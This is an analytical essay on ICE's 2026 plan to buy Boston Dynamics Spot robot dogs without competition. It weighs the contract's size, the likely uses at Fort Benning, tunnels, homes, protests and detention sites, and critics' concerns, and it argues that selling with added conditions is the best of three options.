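ICE's plan to buy the robots appeared on 27 August in a public database where DHS, its parent department, lists purchases it expects to make. According to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026), ICE expected to pay a fixed price of $1 million to $2 million for robots, accessories and support. It planned to buy them without competition, which federal rules allow for some ready-made commercial goods. The contract was to be carried out at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia.

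ICE also published a market-research notice about four-legged robots in general, saying it might not order any (Caldwell, 2026, *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push*). Agencies often use such notices to check that nobody else can supply what they want, so this one doesn't show that ICE was undecided. By 29 September ICE had a contract to use Spot in hazardous places such as tunnels at the southwest border, according to Terpstra. The plan called for an award by the end of the government's financial year on 30 September, so this is probably the same purchase, which would mean Boston Dynamics has already agreed to it.

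The order is small. Spots cost police between about $100,000 and $250,000 each, depending on the equipment, so ICE's budget would buy between 4 and 20. In April 2025 the Army paid $304,395 for two refurbished Spots with arms and accessories, according to GovContractFinder's *Qty two (2) ea. Boston Dynamics Refurbished Spot Robot Enterprise Packages* (2025). That price, about $152,000 each, narrows the estimate to between 6 and 13. Roughly 2,000 Spots were in operation in late 2025, so even the widest range would add only 0.2 to 1 percent. Boston Dynamics could have turned down this order without losing much money, unless other government customers had left too.

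ICE's choice of Fort Benning suggests that its special response teams, the agency's equivalent of SWAT teams, will get some of the robots. ICE trains these teams at the base, according to Truthout's *Who Are the Shadowy Contractors That Are Training ICE’s Attack Teams?* (2026). In 2019 the agency hired a contractor to build replicas of an Arizona house and a Chicago apartment block there for training. The base is also more than 1,000 miles from the tunnels in Arizona. The location isn't proof, because ICE could also train tunnel searchers there.

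Other federal agencies have already planned to use robot dogs in raids. ATF (2024), which polices guns and explosives, sought software for legged robots that its special response teams would use "in the execution of high-risk warrants". DHS's training centres adapted a robot dog called NEO to enter homes ahead of officers. 404 Media's *DHS Has a DoS Robot to Disable Internet of Things ‘Booby Traps’* reports that NEO has an antenna to overload a home's network, so that a suspect can't use smart devices against the officers.

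404 Media identifies NEO as a Ghost Robotics machine, but in February 2026 the same training centres paid Boston Dynamics $28,000 for "NEO maintenance", according to the contract database Federal Compass. The centres may use the name for robots from both makers, in which case Boston Dynamics could already be servicing a Spot that DHS uses to practise house raids.

### ICE's reasons and the company's answer

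ICE wants the robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that could be dangerous for its staff. *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (Barr, 2026) reports that the notice also mentions securing the border and infrastructure. An ICE spokesperson, quoted in NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*, said officers could use a robot to assess a dangerous place before anyone went in, and could sometimes resolve an incident without going in. ICE said the robots would not replace officers or human judgement. DHS also says that assaults on ICE staff have risen sharply, The Daily Wire reported.

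These are reasonable aims, but "situational awareness" means knowing what is going on around you, so the term covers watching a crowd as well as looking down a tunnel.

Boston Dynamics answered with examples of how its customers use Spot, including gas detection, work with suspicious packages, search and rescue, and exploring confined or underground spaces. The company told FedScoop, for *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, that its terms strictly prohibited "any attempted weaponization". It did not mention arrests or protests.

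The company also did not answer questions about what would happen if a customer broke its terms or ethical principles, according to NHPR. It could have pointed to the clause that lets it disable a robot, but it may have preferred not to threaten a federal customer in public, or its lawyers may have doubted that the clause would work against one.

### What worries the critics

Most critics worry more about ICE than about Spot. "The last thing ICE needs is a camera-equipped canine that can open doors," said Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that ICE should explain how the robots would work without violating people's rights. Privacy advocates also asked how long ICE would keep the video and whether it would use face recognition. ICE agents already have a phone app that identifies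 people by their faces, so a promise that Spot can't would offer little reassurance.

In January 2026 Jonathan Ross, an ICE agent who had spent ten years on a special response team, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. In August, 16 senators accused ICE of misusing force in Los Angeles, Chicago, Houston and other places, and asked it to drop a purchase of gloves that give electric shocks. According to The Next Web, ICE announced a $16.7 million contract for 6,000 pairs hours later. ICE argued that the gloves would reduce officers' need for more severe force, including guns.

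ICE's workforce has grown by 120 percent since President Trump took office in January 2025, and the agency has cut its training requirements, according to Truthout. In *ICE and CBP Weapons Spending Report*, Schiff (2026) calculated that ICE's commitments for weapons, ammunition and accessories rose by more than 360 percent in a year. Schiff is a Democratic senator and a critic of the administration, but the figures come from government contract data.

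Some of this evidence has little to do with robots. Ross shot Good in her car on a city street, where no robot dog would have been present, and an agency that doubles its staff will buy more guns. The training cuts are more relevant, because an ICE recruit who has rushed through training might operate Spot much less well than the state police bomb technician who steered it at Hyannis. Boston Dynamics' terms require only that users enrol in its basic course.

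### Four possible uses

Suppose ICE has bought its Spots under the standard sale terms, which ban weapons, intimidation and illegal use. Federal purchasing rules would make it hard to disable a robot quickly, so the last column omits that remedy.

| Use | Do the terms allow it? | Who would notice a breach? | What could the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a tunnel | Yes | ICE staff, and perhaps the company's repair staff | Refuse repairs |
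| Searching a house before an arrest | Probably, if the entry is lawful | The people inside and their lawyers | Complain to ICE, then bring a claim |
| Watching a protest | Usually | Protesters and journalists | Object publicly and refuse new orders |
| Guarding a detention site | Yes, unless ICE means to frighten people | Detainees, guards, visiting lawyers and inspectors | Ask ICE to stop and refuse new orders |

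Tunnel inspection closely fits Boston Dynamics' own description of Spot. If the roof falls in, ICE loses a robot instead of an agent. If the robot finds people hiding, agents can arrest them without breaking the company's terms. The most likely problem is sewage, because some smuggling tunnels in Nogales, Arizona, connect to drains, and the terms treat dirt that soap and water can't remove as prohibited contamination. ICE must give the company written notice of possible contamination before a repair, but it has no duty to report that it has moved a robot from tunnels to house raids. Boston Dynamics would therefore probably learn about contamination before it learned about the change in use.

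Whether a house search is legal depends mostly on the warrant. ICE usually arrests people on administrative warrants, which immigration officers sign. Courts have generally held that officers need a judge's warrant, consent or an emergency to enter a home. But in January 2026 the Associated Press reported on a 2025 internal ICE memo authorizing officers to use only an administrative warrant to force their way into the home of someone with a final deportation order. That month a federal judge in Minnesota ruled that agents had violated the Constitution by entering a man's home without a judge's warrant.

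If ICE sent a Spot into a home on an administrative warrant, Boston Dynamics could argue that the use was illegal and broke the terms. ICE would reply that its lawyers had approved it. The company would then have to ask a contract board or a court to settle a constitutional question about immigration arrests, which no robot maker would want to do. It could also cite the ban on "unstructured use" in homes, but that would be awkward because its police customers also search houses.

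A breach inside a home could easily stay hidden. When police search a home illegally in a criminal case, the defence lawyer has a strong reason to find out, because the judge may throw out the evidence. Immigration courts generally don't exclude evidence on those grounds, and ICE may deport the witnesses before anyone interviews them. An antenna like NEO's could also disable a family's doorbell camera, which might have been the only independent record. The antenna isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the weapons ban probably doesn't cover it.

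Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks the company's ban on misuse would offer almost no reassurance once agents were abusing a robot in the field. He told FedScoop that the practical checks would be the agent with the controller, how the government had set up the network, and lawsuits and public pressure afterwards. He seems right about the moment of abuse, but the company can do more beforehand because it decides what to deliver and to whom.

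Using Spot to watch a protest would break Boston Dynamics' terms only in unusual cases. Officers may generally film people in a public street, so to violate the terms ICE would have to use the robot to frighten protesters, or to punish them for their views, which the Constitution forbids. Both depend on motive, which is hard to prove from a video of a robot standing still.

In February 2026, ICE's firearms and tactical office at Fort Benning ordered up to $1.25 million of less-lethal weapons for controlling demonstrations, according to HigherGov (2026). Putting one of these weapons on a Spot would plainly break the terms. Walking the robot ahead of agents carrying the weapons probably would not, although a lawyer could argue that it "enabled" the weapons by showing agents where to aim.

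Of the four uses, use at a protest would have the most witnesses, but the standard terms don't mention protests. Boston Dynamics' abandoned flash-bang contract barred the police from using the robots to control protests, so the company could have asked ICE for the same promise.

Guarding a detention site is also close to work that Boston Dynamics already supports. The Secret Service used Spots to patrol Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in 2024, and the company's chief legal officer has told Congress that government customers use the robots to guard perimeters. But detainees, unlike the people at Mar-a-Lago, can't leave, and a robot that walks past their dormitory every night could frighten them. The company's terms would forbid this only if ICE intended to frighten them.

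Private companies run most ICE detention, so their guards might end up steering the robots without having signed anything with Boston Dynamics. The sale terms forbid ICE from transferring the software, which gives Boston Dynamics an argument against lending out the robots, but ICE could reply that the guards were working on its behalf. People also protest outside detention sites. ICE listed disturbances there among its reasons for buying shock gloves, and a robot guarding the gate would film everyone who came. If Boston Dynamics allowed guard work but not the surveillance of protests, it would have to tell ICE what the robot should do when a crowd arrived.

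### The best case for selling

Robots can make dangerous arrests safer. In 2021 a Florida man whom the FBI suspected of child sexual abuse crimes used his doorbell camera to watch agents arrive, then shot two of them dead and injured three. DHS gave this attack as its reason for developing NEO. A robot at the door might have drawn his fire. Robots could also protect the people ICE arrests, because an agent outside the house has less reason to shoot out of fear. People who think ICE agents are too quick to shoot should take this argument seriously.

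Refusing would probably not keep robot dogs away from ICE either. DHS already knows Ghost Robotics' machines, and Ghost has let government customers decide how to use them. ICE chose not to run a competition, which suggests that it preferred Spot but doesn't show that it would have gone without a robot if Spot had been unavailable.

Congress also funds ICE and writes the immigration laws. A company that dislikes those laws can campaign to change them, as Boston Dynamics does with laws on armed robots. Its managers have no special authority to decide which federal agencies deserve equipment that makes their work safer.

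### The best case for refusing

The standard terms allow most of what the critics fear. ICE could film a protest, patrol a detention site and search a house with a judge's warrant without violating them. If it did violate them, the company would probably find out late and could do little about it. A company that sells to ICE on these terms is relying on the agency's restraint, and ICE's record gives it less reason to do so than most bomb squads' records would.

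Boston Dynamics has refused customers on weaker grounds than it would have for refusing ICE. It turned down a haunted house because Spot would have scared visitors, even though they had paid to be scared. A family that finds ICE's robot in its hallway at dawn hasn't agreed to that. The company could argue that ICE has a serious purpose and the haunted house did not, but its ban on intimidation doesn't mention purpose.

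The company also has to consider its staff and its home state. Employees who objected to flash-bangs for police may object to ICE as a customer, and the company needs engineers more than it needs 20 sales. In Massachusetts, where it has its headquarters, several cities have moved to restrict ICE operations, and Governor Maura Healey has signed a law to protect people from warrantless arrests, according to NHPR. The state legislature is also considering the ban on armed robots that the company wants, and some legislators may be less willing to help a supplier of ICE.

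Refusing ICE might offend the rest of DHS, which is already a customer. But even defenders of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic accept that a company may decline government work. A company that refuses before signing is probably safer legally than one that sells a product and then restricts its use. A blanket ban would also keep the robot from people the company would like to help, such as ICE agents in a collapsing tunnel.

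### The best case for selling with added conditions

ICE has described the work it wants done, so Boston Dynamics could write that description into the contract. "Situational awareness" is too broad, so the contract should name places and tasks. It could allow ICE to use the robots to inspect tunnels, suspicious packages and damaged buildings, but not at protests or inside detention sites. For homes, it could require a judge's warrant, consent or a life-threatening emergency. If ICE refused to sign a contract limited to the kind of work it had advertised, Boston Dynamics would learn that ICE wanted the robots for something else.

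Limits on equipment would be more reliable than promises. A Spot without an arm can't open a door, whatever purchasing rules apply. Agents could still open the door themselves and send the robot in, but the company would not have supplied the part that makes it most useful in a raid. A robot for inspecting tunnels needs lights and a gas sensor much more than an arm. DHS could buy an arm elsewhere or take one from another Spot, though the company might find out from a serial number in a repair request.

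Leasing would help too. Boston Dynamics' standard lease allows inspections, and its ban on subletting would discourage ICE from passing robots to detention contractors. ICE would not want inspectors in secure buildings, so the company could instead accept a log of dates, places and types of job, checked by an outside auditor. New York's police already keep a similar log, and their policy forbids using Spot for crowd control, so these conditions don't make the robot useless.

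ICE might agree to the conditions and then ignore them, and federal rules would slow any response. But ICE would be easier to criticise for breaking a written promise to stay away from protests than if it had never made one. Reporters and members of Congress could quote the clause, and the company could cite it when refusing the next order. ICE might also treat the conditions as interference and buy from Ghost. The company would then lose a small order, which it would also have lost by refusing.

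### The facts that would decide it

The most important fact is who will operate the robots. If they go to a few investigators who search tunnels, the case for selling is strong, and the standard terms are nearly good enough. If they go to special response teams that arrest families at home, Boston Dynamics should refuse the sale unless ICE accepts the rule on warrants. ICE's past behaviour matters much more in homes than in tunnels, because there is usually nobody in a tunnel to mistreat.

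An order for robots without arms would suggest that ICE plans to use them in tunnels, and an order for robots with arms and loudspeakers would suggest raids. The use policy, which Boston Dynamics' terms for law enforcement require ICE to publish before the first delivery, should also help the company decide. A policy that forbids filming protests and requires a judge's warrant for homes would be a good reason to sell. One that only repeats ICE's assurance to FedScoop that its technology is "consistent with all applicable law enforcement policies" would not help.

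The company could also ask how easily ICE could replace Spot. The replies to ICE's market-research notice would show which other makers offered a suitable robot. If none did, ICE would need Spot enough to accept conditions, and a refusal would have a real effect. If Ghost offered one at the same price, refusing would mainly keep Boston Dynamics out of the work, which may still matter to its staff.

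On the public evidence, selling with added conditions looks like the best of the three answers, because the tunnel work is useful and ICE has not yet shown that it would reject the limits. Boston Dynamics could have added them most easily in early September, before there was a contract. The sale terms don't let the company change a completed sale on its own, but ICE's contract should end in April 2027, and the agency will probably want more support or more robots then. Boston Dynamics could ask for the log and the warrant rule before agreeing.
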